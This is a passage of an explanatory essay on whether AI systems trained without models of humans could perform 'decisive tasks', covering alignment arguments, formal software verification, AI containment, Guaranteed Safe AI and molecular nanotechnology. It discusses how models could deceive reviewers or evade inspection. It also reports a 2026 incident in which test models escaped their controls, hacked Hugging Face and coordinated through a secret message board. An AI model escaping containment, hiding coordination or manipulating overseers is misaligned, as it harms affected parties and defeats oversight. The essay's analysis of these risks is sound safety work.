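# Decisive tasks for AI systems that do not model humans

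## What an AI without models of humans is, and what counts as a decisive task

An AI without human models is an advanced AI system that its developers train and restrict so that it acquires little or no ability to predict people. Such a system might be able to prove theorems, design proteins or plan a machine atom by atom, but not predict what would make a person give up a password or approve a bad design. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Some people in that field think the first very capable systems would be less dangerous if they lacked human models, because deceiving someone requires knowing how that person thinks.

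The AI systems in wide use in 2026 do model humans. Large language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and companies then tune them on people's judgements of their answers. A developer who gave up this data would lose much of what makes present systems useful, and so would need a good reason to do it. The usual answer is that the restricted system has to do only one task, provided that task substantially improves humanity's chances with the more general AI systems that come later. Such a task is called a decisive task, or a "pivotal act" in the alignment literature.

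### Why leave people out

A human model is any representation inside an AI system that lets it predict what people think, want, approve of or do. The fullest argument for doing without them is *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Ramana Kumar, then a research scientist at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment. They imagine a very capable AI that designs the mass transit system of a new city. Engineers run it on invented city data, review the plans and the supporting arguments, and find them convincing. If the system has no human model, the plan probably looks good because it is good, but a system with one may have shaped the plan to fit its prediction of what reviewers will accept, in which case the review is no longer an independent audit. Suppose, for illustration,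 that half of the designs are sound, and that reviewers accept 90% of the sound ones and 10% of the unsound ones. An accepted design is then sound with probability 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05), or 90%. If the system tailors its unsound designs to the reviewers so that they accept 80% of those too, the probability drops to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.40), about 53%, without the reviewers noticing a difference. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that part of the problem remains without human models, since engineers who debug a system until its output looks right are also selecting for output that looks right. They think this selection is much weaker than optimisation within the system.

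Their other main reason is that the first such systems will have bugs, and the harm a bug does depends on what the system has learned. In their toy example, a bug flips the sign of the objective, which seems less bad if the objective is about solving puzzles than if it is about what people want. A good psychological model also makes it much easier for a system to hide activity from its operators, find holes in security arrangements and manipulate people. Only a small design change separates a system that predicts people well from one that uses its predictions against them. An accurate encoding of human values inside a poorly secured system gives outside attackers something to threaten. Two other worries are more speculative. A detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer, and a system that predicts goal-directed people might develop goal-directed parts of its own, though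 Kumar and Garrabrant think the latter adds little risk.

By 2021, Garrabrant's strongest reason for avoiding human models had become inspection, as he said in a public conversation with Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind. He thought that with 20 years of hard work, researchers might learn to read a system's internals well enough to tell reasoning about physics from reasoning about people. He saw no hope of telling a system that models people to help them from one that models people to manipulate them. If all modeling of people were forbidden, inspectors would have some chance of detecting violations. Shah was more optimistic about oversight in general, but he agreed that a system is harder to oversee when its intended task is close to manipulation.

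A safety risk of the exclusion also came up in the same conversation. People who supervise *how* a system reasons, and not just its results, give it a lot of information about themselves. A strict exclusion therefore rules out much of that supervision, and the system has to find its own way of reasoning through something like a long evolutionary search. The result could be alien and hard to understand. Garrabrant accepted this, said the two risks were different in kind, and did not claim to know which was larger.

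### The behaviorist genie and STEM AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had described a system of this sort some years before on Arbital, an online encyclopedia. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's terms, a "genie" is an AI that carries out a series of limited orders, while a "sovereign" pursues long-term goals by itself. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* defines a behaviorist genie as one that is kept from modelling minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. According to Arbital, the name alludes to the psychologists of B. F. Skinner's day, who avoided talking about people's inner mental life. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes a system with this restriction that still understands matter very well, possibly well enough to invent and deploy molecular nanotechnology, which is machinery that builds products by placing atoms or molecules at chosen positions.

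Yudkowsky had two designs in mind. In the first, the AI detects internally when a modelling problem is about to become a problem about a mind, and routes it to the approved class. This is demanding because the detector has to work every time, including when the system models an object that people have partly shaped, as most objects on Earth are. The system might be allowed a somewhat better model of its programmers' intentions, but not one good enough to manipulate them. The second design is an AI that does not improve itself, runs on algorithms its makers understand, and never gets much capability for modelling people. Human monitors could approve each new subject this system takes up and leave human psychology off the list, but they couldn't keep up if it tried to open a new human-related subject every second. With either design, according to Arbital, the builders would still have to solve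 most of the ordinary problems of making a genie safe and correctable.

STEM AI, which Evan Hubinger proposed in 2020, fits modern machine learning better than a behaviorist genie does. Developers train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, then use transparency tools (methods for reading what goes on inside a neural network) to check that it reasons only about those problems. A STEM AI is supposed to hold no models of people, not even the crude ones a behaviorist genie may hold. Hubinger recognized that a model limited in this way could still design another model that is not. He also thought that STEM AI could not do alignment work, which would rule out one of the most obvious uses for an early powerful system.

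Both proposals depend on how capable the system is. Shah mostly accepted that a somewhat superhuman STEM AI could not successfully betray people, since that requires a model of them. He was far more worried about a much smarter STEM AI. If it had goals of its own, it would seek resources and study the outside world to get them. That world includes people, and it could learn about them quickly. Garrabrant did not dispute this, and said he definitely did not want anyone to keep scaling up such systems forever. The restriction is for a limited period and a limited level of ability.

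### Degrees of exclusion

"No human models" can mean two different training regimes. In the stricter one, the system gets no human-made data. It learns inside a simulator or by self-play, as DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules and games against itself. Kumar and Garrabrant think that an AI trained in a virtual environment that a program generates by rule is much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. Garrabrant found it plausible that something close to self-play could teach a system physics or mathematics. Shah would have bet against training a system this way to do good scientific reasoning in general, because learning it from people is so much easier.

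The looser regime keeps human-made technical data and removes material about people. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from structures measured in laboratories, and Shah cited it as proof that superhuman scientific work without human models is possible at least some of the time. A broader current example is Polymathic AI, a research project that builds large models for problems from astrophysics to molecular biology. Its lead, Shirley Ho, started it after hearing at a physics conference that chatbots were about to solve major scientific problems. According to Simons Foundation's *Building an AI That Understands the Universe* (2026), she doubted this because those models learn from text, web images and YouTube videos and have no grounding in physical reality. She wanted better scientific performance, not safety, so the project does not test the safety argument,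 but it suggests that researchers may have other reasons to train on data with few people in it.

Neither regime completely excludes information about people. A transit system is for passengers, so the task already describes them. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even abstract puzzles carry information about whoever designed them, and more so if the designer tuned the puzzles to stand in for some practical problem. A library of formal proofs also records which statements mathematicians thought worth proving. Notation carries information about people too. A physicist who works with Polymathic AI says in Quanta Magazine's *The Physicist Working to Build Science-Literate AI* (2025) that making a model express its findings in symbolic mathematics biases it toward the ideas people have already used to build physics. He means this partly as praise, since the resulting equations are easy to interpret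 and tend to hold up on new data.

Shah thought that how much human information leaks into a system depends mostly on its task, and he preferred to rate the amount from 0 to 10 rather than ask a yes-or-no question. He guessed that supervising a physics system's reasoning as well as its results might multiply the human information it receives by 10, though he admitted to making up the number. The same supervision would add perhaps 1% for a sales and marketing system, which is full of human information anyway. Nobody has a good way to measure the amount. The natural candidate is mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Garrabrant considers it intractable to compute for a large model and suspects that the right concept does not exist yet. For now, the definition can't be much more exact than "little or no ability to predict people".

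### What counts as decisive

The strict sense of a decisive task comes from Arbital's *Pivotal act*, which defines a pivotal act as an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. By late 2021 the term was used for good events that either secure a good outcome or drastically raise its probability. The page treats the term as "guarded", meaning that people should not stretch it. The worry, familiar from research funding, is that someone who finds that a project matters less than hoped will argue that it is still relevant by a longer route.

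A deck of cards can illustrate the threshold for a decisive task. The deck holds a few aces and many other cards, and someone deals until an ace turns up. The aces are superintelligences, with red ones good and black ones catastrophic. Chess programs and voice assistants are ordinary cards, and the dealing continues no matter how many turn up. A card that changed the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be decisive. Making the dealer 1% faster or slower would be too small an effect, and so would raising the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51%, although that would still be an improvement.

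Arbital also excludes any result that helps only by contributing to something large with many other inputs, such as mathematical knowledge, economic growth or goodwill between countries. This rules out many weak candidates. A machine that only certifies theorems fails, because nobody has named a theorem whose certification would change the outcome. Fifty emulated researchers running at 10,000 times normal speed would count, because they would not exist without the AI.

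The page's own examples of decisive tasks are:

- raising human intelligence until the best enhanced people are clearly smarter than anyone alive now;
- whole brain emulation, which means running a scanned brain as a computer simulation accurate enough to behave as the original did, at speeds nearer to those of an AI;
- preventing the appearance of all hostile superintelligences, at least for a time and with acceptable collateral damage;
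- nanotechnology that leads directly to one of the others.

The list excludes curing cancer, proving the Riemann Hypothesis, making a billion dollars on the stock market, and an expensive, unreliable treatment that adds 5 IQ points. Two cases are borderline: a unified world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies, and a widely used gene therapy that brings everyone up to an IQ of at least 120. Most of the positive examples are physical engineering, which is encouraging because an AI might do them without modeling humans. The exception is preventing hostile superintelligences, because these would come from people, who can hide, negotiate and retaliate. People often overlook that a delay of a few years is decisive only if someone has a plan that needs no more than those years, or if the delay can continue until the work is done.

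Some alignment researchers would rather drop the concept of a decisive task. One critic argued in an online discussion that it divides possible actions at an artificial threshold and then pushes people toward heroic plans above it. He said engineers make a nuclear power plant safe by adding many layers of defence so that failures do not spread, not through one grand intervention. A commando raid on the control room could have prevented Chernobyl, but it would be odd to organise reactor safety around such raids. He also expected commercial incentives to pull developers toward alignment as systems grow stronger, without any single event that people would recognise as important at the time. A defender of the concept replied that superhuman AI is too new for general lessons about complex systems to settle much, and that many vaguely helpful measures may never add up to a way out of the dangerous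 period. On this view, naming a specific act at least forces people to face the tradeoffs.

The critic may well be right about AI safety in general, but the strict threshold still seems fair for this proposal. If safety comes from many modest contributions, an AI without human models can make some of them, but so can ordinary systems, which can also help with jobs that involve people. The more one believes in gradual improvement, the less reason there is to build a restricted system. A large effect could justify the restriction if the restricted system can achieve it and nobody could safely get it from an unrestricted one.

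### The usefulness objection

Kumar and Garrabrant raise the main difficulty with their own position, which is how an AI that has solved theorem proving or atomically precise manufacturing (another name for molecular nanotechnology) would then make the future better. Systems that learn from people also get at least some indication from them of what would be useful. For a system without human models, either a human or another such system has to turn each useful goal into an exact task that does not depend on people. Exact objectives are also fragile, since the people who write them leave out things they care about. And giving a superintelligent tool to everyone, or to a few people, does not by itself lead to a future in which anyone's values are realised.

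Shah put the objection in terms of information. An AI could behave in a vast number of ways, and each bit of information about the desired behaviour halves the number that remain. He argued that the most useful systems are the ones that get the most bits about what people want, and that a system with that many bits has a model of humans, whether or not anyone calls it one. Second, an AI that cannot foresee how society will react cannot plan around the reaction, so humans must come up with the plan, and the AI contributes a narrow capability such as a new technology. Shah thought that anyone who was not already a major power would find it hard to steer the world that way. A listener at the 2021 conversation added that even someone who gained control through technology would still have an unsolved alignment problem.

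A decisive task may still exist despite this objection, but people must do part of the work by writing the specification beforehand and deciding what to do with the result. How much they must do varies greatly between technologies.

### Three claims that must all hold

In the 2021 conversation, Garrabrant claimed that people can build an AI that does strong scientific work without modeling humans, that such an AI would be safer, and that it could be enough to save the world. He gave the safety claim a moderate probability and the last claim a small but non-negligible one, but still thought the combination deserved a lot of attention. Shah was more pessimistic about each claim, "but not by much".

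Such small differences grow when the parts are multiplied together. The chance that the whole plan works is the chance that someone can build the system, times the chance that it is safer given that it exists, times the chance that it is enough given both. Neither man gave figures, so the ones below are illustrative.

| Assumption | Can be built | Is safer | Suffices | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
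| Starting guess | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 2.4% |
| Somewhat more pessimistic on each | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 1.2% |
| No human-made data at all | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.8% |
| A convincing decisive task is known | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 12% |

Mild pessimism about every part halves the total. Stricter exclusion raises the safety figure but can still lower the product, because it makes the system harder to build. The last row matters most here because, in the starting guess, the chance that the system suffices could rise as much as tenfold, while the chance of building it could rise at most two and a half times, from 0.40 to 1. If these guesses are even roughly right, looking for a decisive task is the most valuable search.

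Garrabrant had no good example of a sufficient task within known physics, so he offered an imaginary one. In it, the laws of nature grant unlimited computing power to whoever inverts one particular hash function (a scrambling function that is easy to run forwards and very hard to run backwards). An AI with no knowledge of people could work on the hash, and its owners could use the computing power for an alignment method that is safer but needs far more computation than is practical today. Since one can describe a world in which the plan works, whether a sufficient task exists in ours depends on the physical world, not on how intelligence works. General arguments about minds therefore can't settle the question, and somebody has to go through the available technologies one by one. Whether the system can be built is a separate question. Garrabrant worried that doing anything very powerful might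 require reasoning about agents, in which case excluding such reasoning would cripple the system at physics too.

In a comment on Arbital, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher known for methods that rely heavily on human feedback, called the idea too improbable to deserve much attention yet. He would be shocked if developers gave up so much effectiveness for safety, which he thought would require a very well-coordinated group or world and the failure of every reasonable alternative. He also doubted that the restriction makes the problem much easier. He found it hard to imagine developers who could more or less control an AI only until it started thinking about people. He thought such a failure would indicate something deeply wrong that would "probably bite you one way or another".

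His point about cost is a forecast about developers, and the current dominance of language models supports it. His point about benefit is harder to assess. Garrabrant's inspection argument partly answers it, because the restriction only has to make misbehaviour visible and hold long enough for one task, which is much less than fixing a badly aligned system. But the case for the restriction then depends entirely on that task.

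### Four questions for any candidate task

Most of these disputes turn into questions that one can put to a particular technology:

1. Can people specify the task without mentioning people? The rules of Go do this completely. A request for a good transit system does not.
2. Can the system learn the task without data about people, either from self-play and simulation or from technical records that leave them out?
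3. Can people check the result without trusting the system? A program can check a formal proof, and a laboratory can measure a protein. A design whose flaws would show up only after years of use is much harder to audit.
4. Can people turn the result into a strategic change without the system having to understand them? Go passes the first three tests easily and fails here, since a perfect Go player leaves the deck as it was.

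## Formally verified software and hardware

Secure computers could be strategically important, because AI developers, banks and power companies run software that attackers regularly break into. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or chip design meets its specification, and it can rule out many of the flaws that attackers use. It used to take so much labour that engineers reserved it for a few small systems. Most of that labour involves code and logic, so an AI that does not model humans might be able to do it.

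### What a proof about a program covers

Testing runs a program on some inputs, while a proof covers every input that the specification allows. Lean-zip is a good example. AI agents made it by rewriting zlib, a common compression library, in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant (software that checks proofs mechanically). Its specification is a theorem of a few lines, which appears in *AI is rewriting the world's software. Who checks the math?* In ordinary notation:

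For all data *d* smaller than 1 GiB and every compression level *n*, decompress(compress(*d*, *n*)) = *d*.

The specification requires that compressing a file and then decompressing it return exactly the original. It covers far more inputs than anyone could test, and it doesn't mention people. It is also incomplete, since a program that copied its input unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything.

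A proof concerns a mathematical model of the machine that runs the program. The model may cover only the rules of the programming language, or it may also include interrupts, memory transfers and power failures. The proof does not cover anything the model omits, such as how long an operation takes. For a chip, engineers prove that the circuit design carries out the processor's instructions as defined in its manual, but this does not show that the factory made the chip correctly.

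People still have to trust the specification, the machine model, the proof checker and the tools that turn source code into a running program, which together make up the trusted base. Engineers can choose some of it. SampCert, a verified component in an Amazon service for analysing private data, bypasses the Lean language's compiler, according to the Lean project (2026). Its users have to trust a custom conversion tool instead.

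In *Who watches the watchers*, a programmer describes using Anthropic's Claude to search for bugs in lean-zip, a formally verified program. The programmer first removed all theorems and documentation from the code so that signs of verification would not lead Claude to stop searching early. Bowne and Spindler (2026) report that the search found two bugs after 105 million executions, both in code that the proof did not cover.

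### The cost before AI

The standard example of a large verified program is seL4, a microkernel: a small operating-system core that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that seL4 has 8,700 lines of C, about 600 lines of assembly and roughly 200,000 lines of proof. The original verification took about 20 person-years. That works out at about 23 lines of proof for each line of C, and about 435 lines of C per person-year. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that CompCert, a verified C compiler, took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines.

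seL4's developers proved that the C code does what its specification requires and never crashes. They later proved that the kernel enforces access control and stops information from flowing where it should not, according to *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026). A new type of processor requires further work, and the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm chips is recent, according to seL4's own news.

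In HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by red teams (testers acting as attackers), even on a manned helicopter. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann cites this as evidence that formal verification works in principle, but adds that the labour required has historically scaled poorly with system size.

### What AI systems can prove

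*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, September 2025) tested nine language models on a large set of formal specifications, asking for both a program and a proof for each. Counting a task as solved if at least one model succeeded, the models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language whose verifier finds many proof steps by itself, 44% in Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust, and 27% in Lean. The best single model in each language solved 68%, 31% and 18%, respectively.

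In May 2026, *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues) introduced a harder test of 1,006 programming-competition problems in Rust. The strongest model tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, wrote correct code for 97.5% of the problems, an adequate specification for 57.2%, and a proof for 13.8% when given the specification and the code. It produced all three from a plain description for only 6.8%.

Five months later the proof figure was out of date, and proofs for small programs with good specifications had become cheap. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, report that Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 theorems they derived from 1,007 problems, at a median of 3.4 minutes and $1.20 each. Their company, Asymptotic, makes the verifier, and the conditions were easier than in the first test, which allowed one attempt in Verus. Asymptotic's agents worked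 in Lean, tested drafts freely and could submit each proof up to 40 times, though 71% of the proofs passed on the first submission. When the team ran the benchmark's own Verus procedure on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, Opus 5.5 failed on only one.

Specifications are a bigger problem. Xie and colleagues wrote 91 of their specifications by hand, about 9% of the total. An AI agent drafted the others, and at least two human experts reviewed every problem. Automated tests then found 60 incomplete requirements. In one problem, the program must find the first and last position of a number in a sorted list, or return −1 if the number is absent, but the specification accepted the answer [−9, −8]. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions from the vericoding benchmark. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had badly translated ones.

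The results are worse when AI writes the specifications with little supervision. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an existing method with Claude Opus 4.7 on simple Python tasks. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those placed no formal requirement on the output. Only 1.9% referred to a separately defined specification. The team's method requires every program to refer to one, but 11% to 15% of its verified Rust programs still failed hidden tests. The paper gives the example of a program that should find the largest number in a list. If the specification only requires a non-negative answer, a program that returns 0 for the list [5, 3, 7] passes.

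Work on real software supports the same conclusion. Microsoft is rewriting SymCrypt, its core cryptographic library, in Rust, and one of its engineers told Lean that the team verifies code faster than it can write it. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou guided Claude Opus 4.6 through a substantial compiler proof without any human-written proof code. The model used a closely related proof as a template, which had taken experts several months. In *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026), agents researched three existing codebases, wrote their own specifications, proved over 1,200 theorems and found real bugs in a drone autopilot.

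Translating an existing program avoids part of the specification problem because the old program can serve as the specification for the new one. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes a tool that derives the specification automatically from the source code. With it, AI models produced verified translations of 97% of the 1,276 statements in a textbook. Nobody has to explain what users want, but the new program keeps any mistakes in the old one's design.

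People still have to read the specifications that matter. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that these can take up to a thousand lines of Lean for a full cryptographic protocol. Checking them was much easier than checking the mathematical argument by hand, but a mistake in the specifications can make a correct proof useless.

### From cheap proofs to rewritten software

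The strategic hope is that proofs that are easy to produce will let engineers rewrite critical software, making computers that neither human attackers nor AI agents can break into. AI developers could then prevent theft of their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) and test dangerous models in environments that the models cannot leave.

AI can now prove small programs correct quickly, but an operating system is harder. For a function that reverses the digits of a number, Opus 5.5 wrote about 150 lines of proof in two minutes. At that pace, 200,000 lines would take 44 hours. A kernel like seL4 would surely take much longer, since its theorems depend on one another and on definitions that took people years to get right. A small model that Zhang and colleagues trained proved 52% of 660 important seL4 theorems, and the system in *Neuro-Symbolic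 Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* proved up to 77.6% of a different selection. In both cases, people had already written the theorems and the surrounding definitions. Neither result shows that an AI can structure the verification of a new kernel, but the jump on VeriContest makes it unwise to rule that out.

Rewriting the software requires cooperation from its owners as well as proofs. An AI data centre runs many millions of lines of code, and much of it has no exact description of what it should do. Engineers don't have to verify all of it. If a verified kernel keeps programs in separate compartments, an attacker who takes over an unverified program stays in that program's compartment. Verified code need not be slow either, since SampCert is more than twice as fast as an established library at one of its main operations. But the owners of old systems have to decide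 to replace them, train staff and accept some disruption. Even if an AI without human models delivered the new software, it couldn't predict who would refuse it or why.

### What proofs would have changed at Hugging Face

A breach occurred in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, with reduced safeguards, behind controls meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models exploited vulnerabilities in shared infrastructure, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the agents used a secret message board to coordinate the attack.

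Software flaws were only part of what went wrong. OpenAI had missed several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) also points to gaps in monitoring and governance. Credentials also played a role. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI discovered that it was responsible when it asked to have credentials revoked and learned that they already had been.

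The public accounts do not show what a verified system would have stopped in this case. Whether one would stop failures of these general kinds depends on what its specification and machine model include.

| Kind of failure | Would a proof remove it? |
|---|---|
| Flaw in the software that isolates the models | Yes, if the specification rules out the escape and the machine model covers the method |
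| Flaw in an unverified program | No, but a verified kernel can limit the damage |
| Misconfiguration | Only if someone has written down exactly which connections should be possible |
| Stolen password or access key | No, because correct software obeys whoever holds it |
| Deceived employee or ignored warning | No |
| Leak through timing or other hardware behaviour | Only if the model includes it and the chip behaves as the model assumes |

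Proofs might therefore have stopped the chain of exploits early, which would have been very valuable, but they would not have changed what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Verification would mainly strengthen the network protections and confined execution in the plan from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The plan also includes regular security tests, monitoring of the models' reasoning, changes to training and a central process for responding to incidents.

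### Model weights and containment

Secure software alone cannot protect model weights, because staff need access to them and thieves can use routes other than software flaws. Suppose thieves can exploit a software flaw, steal a password and bribe an employee, and each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5%, and perfect software lowers it only to 75%. If the developer had already closed the other two routes, perfect software would lower the chance from 50% to zero. Verification therefore helps most in organisations whose security is otherwise good.

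Containing an AI is somewhat different because the attacker is inside and may know little about people. An AI needs a model of humans to deceive an employee, but it may not need one to exploit a software flaw. Without such a model, it could still escape through technical flaws, as the OpenAI agents did, and verified software would prevent that. The lack of human models would make the AI less able to escape by manipulating people, which no proof can rule out. Together the two measures are much stronger than either alone, at least until the AI learns about people from its work.

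The researcher David Dalrymple (davidad) thinks strong containment is feasible. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, he proposes verifying the whole computing environment before anyone trains a dangerous model in it. He would also verify the proof checkers, control physical access and limit the complexity of the plans that leave the system, to leave no room for hidden messages. He cites HACMS as proof that an unhackable isolation environment is possible, but concedes that doing this for AI hardware would take a large engineering effort. The HACMS result is encouraging, but a red team's failure to break into a helicopter's computer is weak evidence about an AI that is much better at hacking.

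### Guaranteed Safe AI

A more ambitious proposal applies proofs to what an AI does in the physical world as well as to its computer. Dalrymple and colleagues set it out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects, for example by capping the probability of some harm;
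- a verifier, which checks a proof that the AI's behaviour meets the specification within the world model.

For a power grid, for example, the world model consists of equations for generators, lines and demand, and the specification requires voltage and frequency to stay within limits. An AI then searches for a controller and a certificate that the controller will keep the grid within those limits. The certificate could be an energy-like quantity that falls at each step. Finding it may be very hard, but a small trusted program can check it.

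Dalrymple originally hoped that a very capable AI would stay in a verified box and release only plans for limited tasks, each with a proof that the plan avoids catastrophe. This would allow more time to work on the harder problem of giving AI good values. He expected the system to need dangerous capabilities, international agreement on its goals and worldwide limits on computing power for everyone else. If all of this worked, it would probably count as a decisive task, but success would depend as much on politics as on mathematics.

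The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, started the Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 to develop the idea. The programme originally aimed to build consensus that powerful AI should act only through such a checking system, called a gatekeeper. It has since narrowed because, according to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the speed of AI progress made building its own specialised AI systems a poor investment. In the updated programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper has become less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from training models to open-source tools for writing and checking proofs, and the first applications are in cybersecurity.

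ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme ends in 2027, though ARIA was still inviting proposals in autumn 2026 and expected to fund a small number. The programme now aims to make verification much more useful, and its strategic claims are more modest than those in the original plan.

### Where people enter the specification

The main objection to the most ambitious version is that a specification of harm has to describe people. A commenter on Dalrymple's list gave the example of AI-driven persuasion that leaves everyone effectively insane. To rule this out, a specification must distinguish good arguments from manipulation, which seems to require a full account of human values or of sound reasoning.

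Dalrymple replied that the AI in the box argues only that a particular controller meets a specification, not about values. People draft the specification beforehand with help from less capable AI systems. The world model is also deliberately built without detailed knowledge of human behaviour, so the search can't exploit such knowledge, and the score penalises plans that push the world away from the course it would have taken without AI. This makes his design similar to an AI without human models. He conceded that someone could misuse the system by adding a detailed model of how human brains respond to language.

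The commenter was not satisfied, and asked how a system could measure such a departure. Any useful plan has many side effects on people's lives, and the score has to allow those while forbidding propaganda. Dalrymple's ignorance requirement also creates a problem. If people might do anything, including start a war, hardly any plan can guarantee safety, so the specification has to compare plans with a world in which the AI does nothing. Defining that comparison brings back much of the difficulty. The objection seems to succeed against a general specification of catastrophe, at least for now.

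Excluding human models works well for most narrow engineering tasks. The specification for a compiler, an encryption routine or a voltage regulator doesn't mention people, and engineers can usually tell when it is wrong. People still have to choose an acceptable risk of a blackout, but they can set it as a number before the AI starts. Ammann's list of possible applications also includes healthcare triage, where excluding human models doesn't work because the specification would have to say which patients should wait.

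### Whether verified infrastructure would be decisive

Verified infrastructure is probably one important improvement among many. It makes theft and escape harder, and it would make the world safer even if advanced AI never became dangerous. But its effect on the outcome of AI development depends on companies installing it, staff guarding their passwords and developers choosing to contain their models. Arbital's definition excludes shared contributions of this kind. Verified infrastructure also protects everyone alike, so a reckless developer who used it would be harder to rob, but also harder for others to inspect or stop.

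The work also does not need an AI without human models. The systems behind the 2025–2026 results are language models, and even the small seL4 prover started from one. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof regardless of what the proof's author knows about people, so a manipulative AI gains nothing by making a proof persuasive. But people have to review specifications, so such an AI could benefit from writing a persuasive one with a subtle gap. An AI without human models would be a safer author of specifications, provided that people can explain to it what they need.

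The case for formal verification is stronger if a project has some other decisive task for a powerful AI but cannot run the AI safely on ordinary computers. Verified containment could then make the attempt possible, and a single well-funded project could build it without waiting for the rest of the world to replace its software.

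## Designing and building molecular machines

Several of the proposed decisive tasks depend on molecular nanotechnology, which means building products by placing atoms or molecules at chosen positions. Nobody has yet built a general-purpose machine that does this.

K. Eric Drexler's book *Nanosystems* (1992) is the main technical account of how such machines might work and how heat, errors and energy losses would limit them. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift through a liquid or gas and react wherever they collide. Drexler proposed attaching each reactive molecule to a stiff arm in a vacuum and bringing it to one chosen site, where it has nothing else to react with. Chemists call this mechanosynthesis. The arm presses the molecule against the workpiece until a new bond forms, then pulls away until a bond breaks. If the designers chose the bonds well, the new bond holds and the transferred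 atoms stay on the workpiece.

In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two advocates of the technology, describe one of the arms Drexler designed. It would be 100 nanometres (nm) long and 30 nm wide, with 49 parts and about 4 million atoms, not counting its base and controls. Drexler calculated that it might pick the wrong end of a carbon–carbon double bond once in 10¹⁵ operations.

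A single arm would be too slow to make anything large enough to see. According to *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, even at a million atoms per second, it would take more than a billion years to make a gram of product. The plans therefore use enormous numbers of machines working in parallel. Small machines make parts, and larger ones join them.

### Heat and stiffness

Heat keeps every part of a machine in motion. If the tool behaves like a weight on a spring, the standard deviation of its position in any one direction is

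σ = √(kT/s)

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the absolute temperature and s is the stiffness in newtons per metre (N/m). Stiffness is the force needed to push the tip aside, divided by the distance it moves. The formula follows from the fact that heat gives the spring an average energy of ½kT, which must equal ½sσ².

| Temperature | σ at 10 N/m | σ at 0.1 N/m |
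|---|---|---|
| 300 K (room temperature) | 0.02 nm | 0.2 nm |
| 77 K (liquid nitrogen) | 0.01 nm | 0.1 nm |
| 4 K (liquid helium) | 0.002 nm | 0.02 nm |

A carbon–carbon bond is about 0.15 nm long. At room temperature, the stiffer tool is off by at least that much less than one trillionth of the time, while the softer one is off by at least that much almost half the time. Cooling to 4 K makes the soft tool about as steady as the stiff one is at room temperature, which is one reason laboratories do this work in extreme cold. The formula leaves out quantum motion, so it somewhat underestimates the error at 4 K. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, gives 10 N/m as a typical stiffness for diamond-like components a few nanometres in size.

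Proteins are much softer than diamond. If a diamond rod 10 nm long and 2 nm thick is fixed at one end, thermal motion at room temperature moves its free end by about 0.04 nm. A typical protein is roughly 300 times less stiff as a material, so the free end of a protein rod the same size moves by about 0.8 nm, or five bond lengths. Making the protein rod three times as thick reduces this to less than 0.1 nm, so thickness can partly make up for softness. But shrinking a whole device makes it less stiff, so designers can't make protein arms both small and accurate.

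Living cells do very precise chemistry with soft proteins. The reacting molecules fit snugly into a pocket on an enzyme's surface, where many weak contacts, rather than a long arm, hold them in the right position. Protein-like tools can therefore be accurate when the workpiece binds to the tool, but they are poorly suited to putting a reactive fragment at an arbitrary spot on a bare surface at room temperature, which is what Drexler's more advanced machines would do.

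### The dispute over feasibility

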